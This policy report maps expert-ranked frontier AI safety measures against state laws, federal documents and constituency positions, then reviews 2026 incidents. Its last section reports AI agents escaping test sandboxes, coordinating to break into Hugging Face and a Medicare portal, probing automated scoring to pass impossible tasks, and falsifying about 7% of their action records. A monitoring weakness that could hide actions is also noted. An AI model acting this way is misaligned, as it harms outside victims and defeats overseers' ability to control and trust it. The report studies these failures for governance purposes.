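The table covers the eight priority measures from the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, plus registration of training runs and protection of weights. "Required" means a large developer would break the law by skipping the measure entirely, and "promised" means companies have voluntarily committed to it. "Weakened" means the text includes the measure without a central part of what the experts rated. The table omits SB 813 and AB 1405 because they mainly concern assessors.

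| Measure | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | Accord 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before deployment | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Incident reporting and security information sharing | Weakened | Weakened | Required | Required | Required | Absent |
| Whistleblower protection | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent | Required | Absent |
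| Pre-deployment risk assessment | Weakened | Promised | Required | Required | Required | Weakened |
| Risk-focused governance structures | Absent | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Promised |
| Intolerable-risk thresholds | Absent | Promised | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Absent |
| Outside assessment of a company's own testing | Absent | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Required | Promised |
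| Filtering of inputs and outputs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Registration of training runs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Weakened | Weakened | Absent |
| Protection of model weights | Promised | Promised | Required | Required | Required | Absent |

The first row covers what the experts rated, an audit of a model before its release. Illinois instead requires a yearly audit of whether a company followed its own framework, so a model could be on sale for months before an auditor looked at how the company had tested it. The law comes closer to another measure on the list, outside assessment of a company's own testing. So does the accord, in which the outside evaluator checks the company's controls.

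All three states require risk assessments, incident reports and some protection of model weights, but they leave much to the company's discretion. A developer must write down how it secures its weights and then follow what it wrote, but no state requires security strong enough to keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

Signed commitments and laws differ most clearly on risk thresholds. The Seoul text commits signatories not to develop or deploy a model whose risks can't be kept below the limit. The state laws require a company to explain which thresholds it uses and how it responds when a model reaches them, but they don't require it to stop. New York had a provision closer to a stopping rule but dropped it.

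The voluntary accord is more specific about governance than the state laws. It includes a board committee and an internal oversight team, two of the structures that experts rated in 2024. The state laws require companies to have governance practices but let them decide what those practices are.

Some of the gaps in the table are smaller than they appear. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, but New York's general labour law already protects employees who disclose a substantial danger to public safety. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file statements about their ownership and contacts, so the states will learn who builds frontier models but not when a training run begins.

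Filtering does not appear in any of the laws or signed commitments. A likely reason is that it is one technique among many, and the laws let developers choose their safeguards. A company can still include filtering in its published framework and would then have to use it.

The three binding state laws are also narrower than the 2023 commitments, which covered bias and privacy alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The state laws deal with catastrophic risk, so they are not a victory for both agendas. Separate laws address discrimination by automated systems. In May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the best known of these, the state's 2024 AI Act. The new law relies mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

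The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers nearly everything in the table. Signatories must decide in advance which levels of risk are unacceptable and hold back a model that reaches them, and in most cases they must bring in independent evaluators. The chapter lists filtering as an example of a safeguard. The AI Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model reaches a set amount of training compute, which is the closest any of these texts comes to registration of training runs.

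### How independent audits became law in Illinois

Legislators had tried to require audits before. A 2024 version of California's SB 1047, as summarised by the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, would have required annual third-party audits from January 2026, but the governor vetoed the bill. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech put audits into another proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which also covered chatbots used by children, before he sponsored SB 315 in the House.

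The audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Probably only a handful of developers currently meet both conditions. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it complies with its own safety framework. The full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the public gets a summary with sensitive details removed.

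Compliance with a company's own framework is a limited standard. Suppose a developer writes that before each release it will run three tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons, and will delay the release if any test shows that it can. If the developer runs only two, an auditor would find a violation. If it had promised only one easy test and run it, the auditor would find nothing wrong. The law limits this problem somewhat by listing subjects that every framework must cover, and publication lets outsiders criticise a weak one.

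The FRONTIER Act would set a stricter standard. Federally licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A verifier could then fail a company that fully followed an inadequate framework, but someone would first have to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

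OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill throughout, as did Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Secure AI specifically wanted the audits. The main objection came from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

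Her objection is fair where a framework uses phrases like "appropriate safeguards", which an auditor has to interpret. It is weaker where the framework is specific, because whether a company ran a test, for example, is a question of fact. Didech addressed a different worry, that nobody could do the audits. He said legislators had looked into this and found both small specialist firms and large international accounting firms that could. But experience in financial auditing wouldn't by itself qualify a firm to judge a test on pathogens.

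Legislators kept the audit clause but clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of an audit and the protection of trade secrets, partly in response to Anthropic, Secure AI and Senate Republicans. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and added that the act gives private citizens no right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

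The Illinois Senate approved the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, little more than a year after RAND's panel had put mandatory audits among the least promising policies. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York already required a single audit when a developer first became large enough for the law to cover it. But the law firm Latham & Watkins found no counterpart to Illinois's audit requirement in New York or California law, and New York's amended RAISE Act has no section on audits. The firm is more likely to be right, so Illinois is probably the first state to require such an audit.

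### What federal documents cover

The state laws name specific measures. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines how federal policy treats AI more broadly. It compares 684 federal documents from AGORA that had major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026 with ratings by the 272 experts in the MIT Delphi study, who had judged how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to 24 risks.

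An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document for every risk and sector. A document scored 1 if it didn't mention the risk or sector, 2 if it covered it in no more than a few sentences, and 3 if it described clear governance measures. The project that produced the scores first compared several models with human reviewers, but on only six documents.

Hung and colleagues measured mismatch by converting each vulnerability rating from a 1 to 5 scale to a 0 to 1 scale, then subtracting the share of documents about a risk that also mention the sector. For example, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, which is a 5 and converts to 1. Only 20% of the documents that cover fraud mention finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A gap of zero would require every document about fraud to mention finance, which would be undesirable, so the researchers use the scores to rank sectors rather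 than to measure how much regulation is missing.

Finance and health care had the largest mismatches when the researchers also accounted for the level of detail. Experts gave finance the highest possible median rating for 17 of the 24 risks, but under 30% of the documents on any broad area of risk mention it. Public administration appears in more than half of the documents in every area, although experts considered it less vulnerable than many other sectors.

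The counts by risk are more useful for comparing constituencies:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |
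| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 |
| Harm from interactions between AI agents | 9 | 1 |

About 43% of the federal documents that mention weapons include detailed measures on them, and the share for discrimination is similar. Loss of control gets much less attention than misuse. Power centralisation gets almost none, although it worries many rights organisations and ranked high in the MIT panel's estimates of catastrophe. The figures for weapons are slightly uncertain because an appendix to the paper swaps the descriptions of weapons and fraud, probably through a typing error.

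The 684 documents include bills that never passed, so the study doesn't show what federal law requires. A major executive order counts the same as a minor clause. The longest delay the researchers cite between proposal and enactment, 664 days, was for a flood-forecasting act with a section on research fellowships at the National Weather Service. AGORA also leaves out most general laws. A bank that uses AI must still obey banking law, so the gap for finance may be much smaller in practice. Because the researchers coded risks and sectors, the results can't show how often audits or incident reporting appear.

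### What enactment cannot show

The California, New York and Illinois laws are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because drafters in New York and Illinois copied California's list instead of judging independently which measures matter most. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template behind all three. Copying makes compliance easier for companies, and legislators may reasonably prefer a text that has already overcome opposition in another state.

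Legislators also vote on whole bills. The 110 House members in Illinois approved audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection together, and some may have accepted a measure they disliked to get the others. The unanimous vote therefore doesn't show how many would have supported the audit clause alone.

Bargaining can change who must follow a measure without changing what it requires. In 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to spare small start-ups. The threshold had risen to $500 million when the bill became law. A developer with $300 million in revenue would have had all the duties under the committee's version but is exempt from most of them under the final one.

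A measure can also be missing from law because one powerful opponent blocked it, even if legislators supported it. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called unfixable, and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

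## How far the lists coincide, measure by measure

The state laws and signed commitments show which measures legislators and company lawyers accepted, but not whether the groups backing a measure wanted the same thing. That requires comparing what the experts rated with what each group has asked for, including what the measure would require a company to do.

### Coding the measures

The table covers the eight priority measures from the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues and the top five from the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues. Risk assessments and third-party audits are on both lists, so the table has 11 measures.

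"Same" means members of the constituency have publicly asked for or promised roughly what the survey described. "Different" means they use the same name for something else. "Silent" means the documents discussed in earlier sections contain no clear position. A fourth code, "Opposed", applied to none of the 11. The codes are judgements based on those documents, not findings by the survey researchers, and another reader could reasonably change several.

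| Measure | Extreme-risk specialists | Ethics and rights organisations | AI companies | National-security bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before deployment (both lists) | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment (both lists) | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Incident reporting (2024) | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| Whistleblower protection (2024) | Same | Silent | Same | Silent |
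| Risk-focused governance structures (2024) | Same | Silent | Same | Silent |
| Intolerable-risk thresholds (2024) | Same | Silent | Different | Silent |
| Outside assessment of a company's own testing (2024) | Same | Silent | Same | Silent |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs (2024) | Same | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations (2023) | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| Safety restrictions on use (2023) | Same | Different | Same | Silent |
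| Red teaming by outsiders (2023) | Same | Silent | Same | Silent |

Four of the 11 are consensus measures, meaning that all four constituencies back them at least in name: audits, risk assessments, incident reporting and dangerous-capability evaluations. Only risk assessments have the same content for everyone, and that depends on coding two cells generously. EPIC and AI Now have called for more careful testing and risk assessment but haven't spelled out what an assessment of a frontier model should contain. For the security bodies, the main evidence is RAND's suggestion that developers write safety cases. If those two cells were coded strictly, no measure would have the same content for all four constituencies.

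The code for audits in the companies column is also debatable. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wanted outside testers to check each of the largest models for four dangers, which is close to what the experts rated. Anthropic's draft bill in October would have let evaluators certify themselves. Someone who gives the draft bill more weight than the essay would change this cell to "Different". The companies column mostly reflects Anthropic and OpenAI, because Meta and others have committed to less.

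"Silent" is the least reliable code. Rights organisations have no obvious reason to object to whistleblower protection, and they may well support it in documents about other bills. The 14 silent cells therefore don't show that a group refuses to back a measure, but they also don't show that anyone is working on it, which is what a funder needs to know.

On thresholds, companies backed a different measure from the one in the 2024 survey. The survey described limits set by a third party, such as a regulator or standards body, with an immediate halt when a model crosses one. At Seoul, companies promised to stop at limits they chose themselves.

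### How much overlap chance would produce

Companies back the same content as the experts for six of the eight priority measures from 2024. Overlap this high is expected of any group that supports most measures, whichever list is used.

If a group backs *b* of *N* measures independently of the experts' ranking, it will on average match *k* × *b*/*N* of the experts' top *k*. A group that backs 20 of the 27 measures in the 2024 survey would match about 8 × 20/27 = 5.9 of the top eight by chance, so matching six is unremarkable. It would match six or more about two-thirds of the time, and all eight about 6% of the time.

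Matching six of the eight priority measures would be surprising only for a group that backs 12 or fewer of the 27 measures, since its chance of matching six or more would be below 5%. Companies almost certainly back more than 12. For eight of the 27, including customer screening, information security and harmlessness training, the sources Uuk and colleagues list include a document by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. None of those eight is a priority measure, so adding them to the six matches gives at least 14 measures that some leading company supports or uses. A group backing 14 would match six or more priority measures by chance about one time in eight, so the six matches are weak evidence that companies particularly favour the priority measures.

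Security bodies back only three of the eight measures, but they back fewer measures overall. If they back only those three and the protection of model weights, three or more matches would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Their three matches may therefore be slightly more informative than the companies' six. This assumes that the list of measures they back is complete, and they publish little.

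Rights organisations match one of the eight measures. This is about what chance would produce, since a group that picked four of the 27 at random would match 1.2 on average. No measure on the list was designed only to address discrimination, so these organisations had few opportunities to show what they want.

The 2023 survey is even less suitable for counting matches. A majority of respondents supported 49 of its 50 measures, so almost any of them that another group favoured would count as a match.

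The formula also assumes that groups pick measures at random, which they don't. Cheap and vaguely worded measures are popular with all of them, so two groups can match more often than chance predicts without sharing any priorities.

The two surveys also cannot confirm each other. They share an author, and Uuk and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as a source for 15 of their 27 measures, including all five that respondents picked most often. At least three people, Anthony Barrett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Iason Gabriel, are named as respondents in both papers, and there may be more, since many respondents stayed anonymous. The high ranking of audits in both surveys is therefore partly the result of one community answering similar questions about similar measures.

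### Four kinds of third-party audit

Third-party audits have more support than almost any other measure, so what each group means by them matters most. Audits for discrimination, dangerous capabilities and security already exist in some form. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a much broader audit, in which outside experts would check the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable models and compare those companies' systems and practices with relevant standards.

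| | Discrimination audit | Dangerous-capability audit | Security audit | Frontier AI audit (2026 proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A system in use, such as a hiring tool | A model, ideally before release | The networks, hardware and staff that protect weights and data | The whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making |
| Access | Enough to submit cases and see the results, plus training data to find the cause | The model with and without its safeguards | Internal systems, and permission to attack them | From limited internal information to nearly everything, depending on the level of assurance |
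| Standard | Equal treatment, often defined by law | Mostly the company's own thresholds | Published security standards, or the ability to keep out a certain kind of attacker | The company's own claims and policies, regulations and industry best practice |
| Consequence | Correction, compensation or an end to the use | More safeguards, restricted access or a delayed release | Repairs to weak points | A report that the company, customers, insurers and regulators can act on |

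Suppose a company sells access to a model, and a recruitment firm uses it to sort job applications. A discrimination audit finds that the firm's tool shortlists far fewer people with foreign names. A dangerous-capability audit finds that the model can't help with biological weapons. A security audit finds that 40 employees can copy the weights without anyone noticing. All three auditors did their jobs well, but none could have found what the others did. The company could truthfully say that the model has passed a third-party audit, but people would learn almost nothing from that statement.

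A frontier audit would probably catch the security problem and check the weapons result, but it would probably miss the discrimination. Brundage and colleagues cover four categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons, fraud and sexual images of people who didn't consent
- unintended behaviour, including loss of control
- theft of or tampering with models and data, including users' data
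- harm that emerges from people's relationships with AI, such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm

Discrimination is not one of the categories. The proposal also leaves out firms that only use or integrate someone else's model, so it would not cover the recruitment firm.

The researchers tested the categories on the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that they covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. This supports the list, but the exceptions matter to rights organisations because much of the discrimination they worry about comes from simple software. A wrongly rejected application also may not look very significant until the same thing has happened to thousands of people.

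Still, rights organisations would get more from a frontier audit than from a test for weapons alone, because the audit also covers fraud, non-consensual intimate images, privacy violations and self-harm. These harms affect identifiable people today, and an organisation that works on them could support the proposal for its own reasons.

#### Why the proposal covers the whole company

Mökander distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system does with different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine how well a company manages quality and risk. Discrimination and capability audits are usually technology-oriented. The yearly audit in Illinois is process-oriented, since it checks whether a company followed its own framework. Mökander argues that an effective audit needs elements of both, and that researchers in the two traditions rarely talk to each other.

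Brundage and colleagues combine them because an auditor who assesses one part of a company correctly can still be wrong about the company as a whole. For example, an auditor may test the main public product and miss an internal version with fewer safeguards. The company may change a filter a week after the test. Or the public product may be well protected while the weights are easy to steal.

The proposal has four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first, an auditor spends a few weeks or months testing one system and relies heavily on what the company says. At the second, the auditor has months to work, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's tests. The third would involve several years of access to everything relevant. At the fourth, the auditor would have to detect deliberate deception even by a well-resourced company. This level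 might be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The researchers estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a first-level audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. As of January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible.

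A hospital choosing a supplier and an extreme-risk specialist would both say in a survey that they support third-party audits, but they could mean different levels of audit. The first level might satisfy the hospital. It would not satisfy a specialist who worries that a company will conceal a dangerous model, because the auditor at that level mostly takes the company's word.

#### Who pays and who decides

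At the third level, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. At lower levels, they want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would have allowed companies to pay their auditors directly. Much of what the other groups call third-party auditing would not meet Hartmann and colleagues' stricter definition.

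In the proposal, the researchers also prefer private auditors, supervised by public bodies, to government ones. They doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. But security bodies have classified knowledge that private auditors usually lack. Governments could sensibly run the weapons tests and private auditors could do much of the rest, though the two would need to share enough information for someone to judge the company as a whole.

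*Frontier AI Auditing* is more useful as a specification than as evidence that experts want such audits, because it describes in detail what the surveyed experts could only approve in general. It isn't independent evidence, since Dreksler co-wrote both it and the two surveys, and at least five of its authors answered the 2024 survey. According to the paper, its authors also don't necessarily endorse all of it.

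### Incident reporting has the same problem

The groups also differ on what counts as an incident and who should be told about it. In the 2024 survey, reports would go to "appropriate stakeholders such as select governments". OpenAI would add the organisations whose systems a model has entered, and rights organisations would add the public and the people harmed.

These demands are easier to combine than the different audits, because a company can send versions of the same report to each group. Adapting a report takes much less work than hiring a second team of auditors.

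Defining an incident is harder, and one expert told Uuk and colleagues that reporting may work better for discrete harms than for cumulative ones. An AI agent that breaks into a bank does so at a particular time. If a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice in Portuguese than in English, individual conversations may not look like incidents, even if thousands of patients are worse off after a year. A law that only requires reports of sudden events would serve specialists and security bodies well but do little for these patients. Adding regular reports on error rates for different groups would help them, but that is a separate duty that requires its own data and has its own costs.

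### The measures with the least shared support

A funder concerned with extreme risk may care more about the measures that other groups don't ask for. The three that stand out are thresholds that force a halt, registration of large training runs, and limits on open release (publishing the weights of powerful models). The table uses the same codes as before.

| Measure | How specialists rated it | Rights organisations | AI companies | Security bodies |
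|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds that force a halt | Picked by 55% of AI safety experts in 2024 | Silent | Different | Silent |
| Registration of training runs | 43rd of 50 in 2023 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Limits on open release | 37th of 50 in 2023 | Silent | Opposed | Silent |

Of these measures, only thresholds are clearly a priority for the specialists that other groups have neglected.

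#### Thresholds

Thresholds came first when 15 conference attendees rated the early list of measures for Uuk and colleagues. That result deserves little weight alone, since 15 people at one event can hardly represent the field, and a majority didn't consider any measure extremely effective. One participant commented that thresholds would be effective "if identified by legitimate 3rd parties". The version those participants rated didn't specify who would set the limits. The later survey specified a third party, which made the measure stricter, and specialists still gave it considerable support.

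Many respondents to the main survey pointed out how hard it is to define a limit, especially for harm to democracy or harm from bias. Several doubted that a company would halt while its competitors carried on. Support for pausing fell considerably when Schuett and colleagues asked about it in more detail in their survey on thresholds. Specialists therefore agree more on the need for a way to stop dangerous development than on a rule for when to use it. Working out such a rule may be a better use of money than campaigning for thresholds in general.

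#### Registration of training runs

Registration has little support from other groups, and experts don't rank it highly either. In the comments, some experts pointed out that it would not directly reduce risk unless the authority could act on the information. Others thought it could keep governments from being surprised and help prepare for later rules. One worried that a register could turn into a licensing system for using computing power, which officials might abuse.

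The 2024 survey may have understated registration's value for extreme risk. A couple of experts thought registration was more relevant to existential risks or "lab accidents" than to the four harms on the questionnaire, which didn't list loss of control separately. They could be right, because a company can lose control of a model during training, before release. But specialists in the 2023 survey answered questions about AGI, and registration came 43rd there too. A funder who wants to support registration needs to explain why most of the specialists underrate it.

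#### Limits on open release

The 2023 statement allowed open release if a company could show that it was safe, and 14% of respondents disagreed, one of the highest rates in the survey. The final 2024 list had no separate measure on open release. Its measure on releasing models in stages included a requirement for staged release through a company-controlled interface before anyone could publish the weights, but experts who picked that measure may not have been thinking about open models.

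The table says "Opposed" for companies because of Lehane's stance on open models and Meta's habit of publishing weights, though not every company agrees.

Limits on open release could matter more than their rank suggests because other measures depend on them. Experts in 2024 repeatedly wrote that customer screening, staged release and restrictions on further training don't work well for open models. Publishing a model's weights lets people bypass these controls, just as stealing the weights would. A threshold that stops further deployment also comes too late for copies people have already downloaded.

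Openness also has benefits that other constituencies want. Researchers can inspect an open model without asking the company for permission, which would make it easier to look for the causes of discrimination. Brundage and colleagues mostly leave open models out of their proposal, partly because auditors don't always have the same trouble getting access to them. A limit that applies only to models that fail a dangerous-capability evaluation would alienate fewer of the specialists' potential allies than a blanket limit on open release, and it would be closer to the statement that most specialists supported.

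### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Few of these differences matter if people can support the same policy for different reasons. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued that researchers concerned with near-term harms and those concerned with long-term risks should cooperate on selected policies that benefit both, while keeping their separate views.

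They based this on an idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who called such a compromise an incompletely theorised agreement. For instance, three people may agree to protect a rare plant because one thinks it has a right to exist, another hopes it will yield a medicine, and the third enjoys seeing it on walks. If they first had to agree on why nature matters, the plant might die out before they protected it.

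Nobody can currently prove how likely an AI catastrophe is, but legislators will vote on AI bills anyway. If the two communities spend their time disputing that probability, they may fail to support a measure that would benefit both. Cooperation also lets a small field put more pressure on companies with far more money for lobbying. The Tech Oversight Project's support for New York's RAISE Act is an example of successful cooperation.

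The main objection is that such an agreement lasts only until someone has to settle the details. All four constituencies can agree that "Companies should have third-party audits" because the statement leaves out what the auditor tests, who chooses the auditor and what happens after a failure. The surveys partly support this objection, since agreement with outside checks was lower in the survey on thresholds, which specified who could carry them out.

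Illinois is a partial counterexample, because legislators there specified the details of an audit and the bill still passed easily. They managed this partly by having auditors check each company against its own framework, which avoided the question of how much risk is acceptable. Agreement on a measure can survive the drafting of a law if the measure is made less demanding. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether legislators later go further.

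Agreement on a measure probably holds better when people's reasons for supporting it don't affect its design. Those reasons hardly affect the design of whistleblower protection. A law can forbid companies to fire employees for reporting a serious danger, whether that danger is a pathogen or a biased benefits system. The drafters must still decide which dangers count, but they can add one without removing another. Incident reporting is similar, since covering a second type of incident mostly requires a longer reporting form.

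Audits are harder because the auditors' time is limited. Suppose a regulator can pay for ten specialists. Rights organisations want six of them to test for discrimination, and extreme-risk specialists want eight to test for weapons and loss of control. To settle this, the two groups would have to discuss which harm is worse or more likely, which the agreement had allowed them to avoid. More money would help, but a budget cut would bring the dispute back.

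Thresholds are the hardest measure to agree on, because drafters have to specify which harm they mean and how much of it is intolerable. Someone who thinks a model has a one in ten chance of escaping human control will want a very different limit from someone who considers this science fiction. They could perhaps agree that a company must publish a limit and obey it, but they would still disagree about what the limit should be.

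A campaigner can therefore rely on broad coalitions for reporting duties, employee protections and the legal power to inspect companies. Allies will disagree about the content of audits anyway, so it makes sense to negotiate the tests and the budget with them before the bill is public. To win support for thresholds, extreme-risk specialists will have to persuade others of at least part of their view of the risk, because people can support "safety" without sharing that view.

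## What happened where the top-ranked measures were used

The rankings record what experts expected the measures to do. By late 2026, companies and governments had also used several of them on frontier models. Most of the published detail concerns OpenAI, because it was behind the year's best-documented incident and published a long account of it. Competitors may have had similar problems and disclosed less.

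### Outside tests before and after release

Outside testing most clearly affected releases when a government did it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after a preview for "trusted partners" only. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked for this limit so it could assess the model's capabilities. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the government also stopped Anthropic from offering its Mythos model to foreigners in June, then lifted the ban on 30 June.

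In both cases officials influenced who could use a model and when, which a voluntary audit can't do unless the company agrees. But neither case shows that the restrictions prevented an attack. OpenAI may have limited its preview just to allow time for testing, regardless of what the tests found.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards in a 2026 pilot project. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

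OpenAI has agreed to "at least some form of embedded evaluators", as Zvi put it in *AI #197* in December. It is too early to say what the evaluators will find.

### Tests that led to break-ins

Nearly all the specialists in the 2023 survey supported dangerous-capability evaluations. In July 2026, one of these evaluations, run by OpenAI, harmed another company. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and it gave them weaker safeguards than its public products have to see what they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data.

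OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The test's design contributed to the problem. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. METR found that some agents had impossible tasks. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky ways to get a passing score.

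*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

These cases show that a dangerous-capability evaluation needs its own risk assessment, covering what happens if the model escapes. They aren't a good argument against testing, since without it OpenAI might have discovered what its models could do only after releasing them.

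The attack also revealed a gap in the top-ranked measures. The model behind most of it was for internal research only, so a pre-deployment audit or risk assessment might never have covered that model. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, in the same week that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. A government can delay a model's release without affecting how the company uses the model in its own test environment. California's requirement to assess the risks from models used internally comes closer to covering this case.

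### How quickly OpenAI told the victims

A few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some data that was not public. The two cases are useful to compare because OpenAI handled both.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 10–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
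| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| When OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| When OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Delay between knowing and telling | About a day | At least four weeks |

Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion publicly and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In Australia, nobody outside OpenAI appears to have noticed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that it might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

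The company was much quicker when the victim already knew about the attack. This supports a legal duty to report, which is most useful when the victim doesn't know. But two cases can't establish why the delays differed. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and the company was also reviewing billions of past agent runs. He now thinks it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to notify victims immediately.

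A duty on companies would not have removed every delay. OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. One expert in the 2024 survey had worried that authorities would receive more incident reports than they could handle, but the trouble here came from a single report sent to the wrong inbox.

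OpenAI also shared information poorly internally. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for others and some cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident because the agents' activity had caused an outage. The leaders who handled it didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. After they had the affected system rebuilt, the tests resumed. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and on 10 July they began using stolen access to Hugging Face.

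Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. Supporters of incident reporting want companies to learn from near misses like this one. Reporting it to the government in May might have helped, but so might a rule that every team send such observations to one person with the authority to stop the tests.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed old records after the Hugging Face attack. The wider review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Requiring OpenAI to report known incidents would have revealed few of these without also requiring it to look for them.

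### What the outside investigators could examine

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They read more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, with a lot of help from AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits.

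The investigators and OpenAI emphasized different reasons for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI considered the agents' search for answers online a main cause. The investigators thought the agents were mostly trying to find out how the automated scoring worked, since they already had a way to produce the answers. OpenAI's account also describes this interest in the scoring. The difference in emphasis matters for prevention because hiding the answers better wouldn't have removed the agents' reason to attack.

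The investigators also found that in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. The falsifications were small, but auditors rely on such records to find out what a model did, so an audit of a capable agent may need evidence that the agent can't alter.

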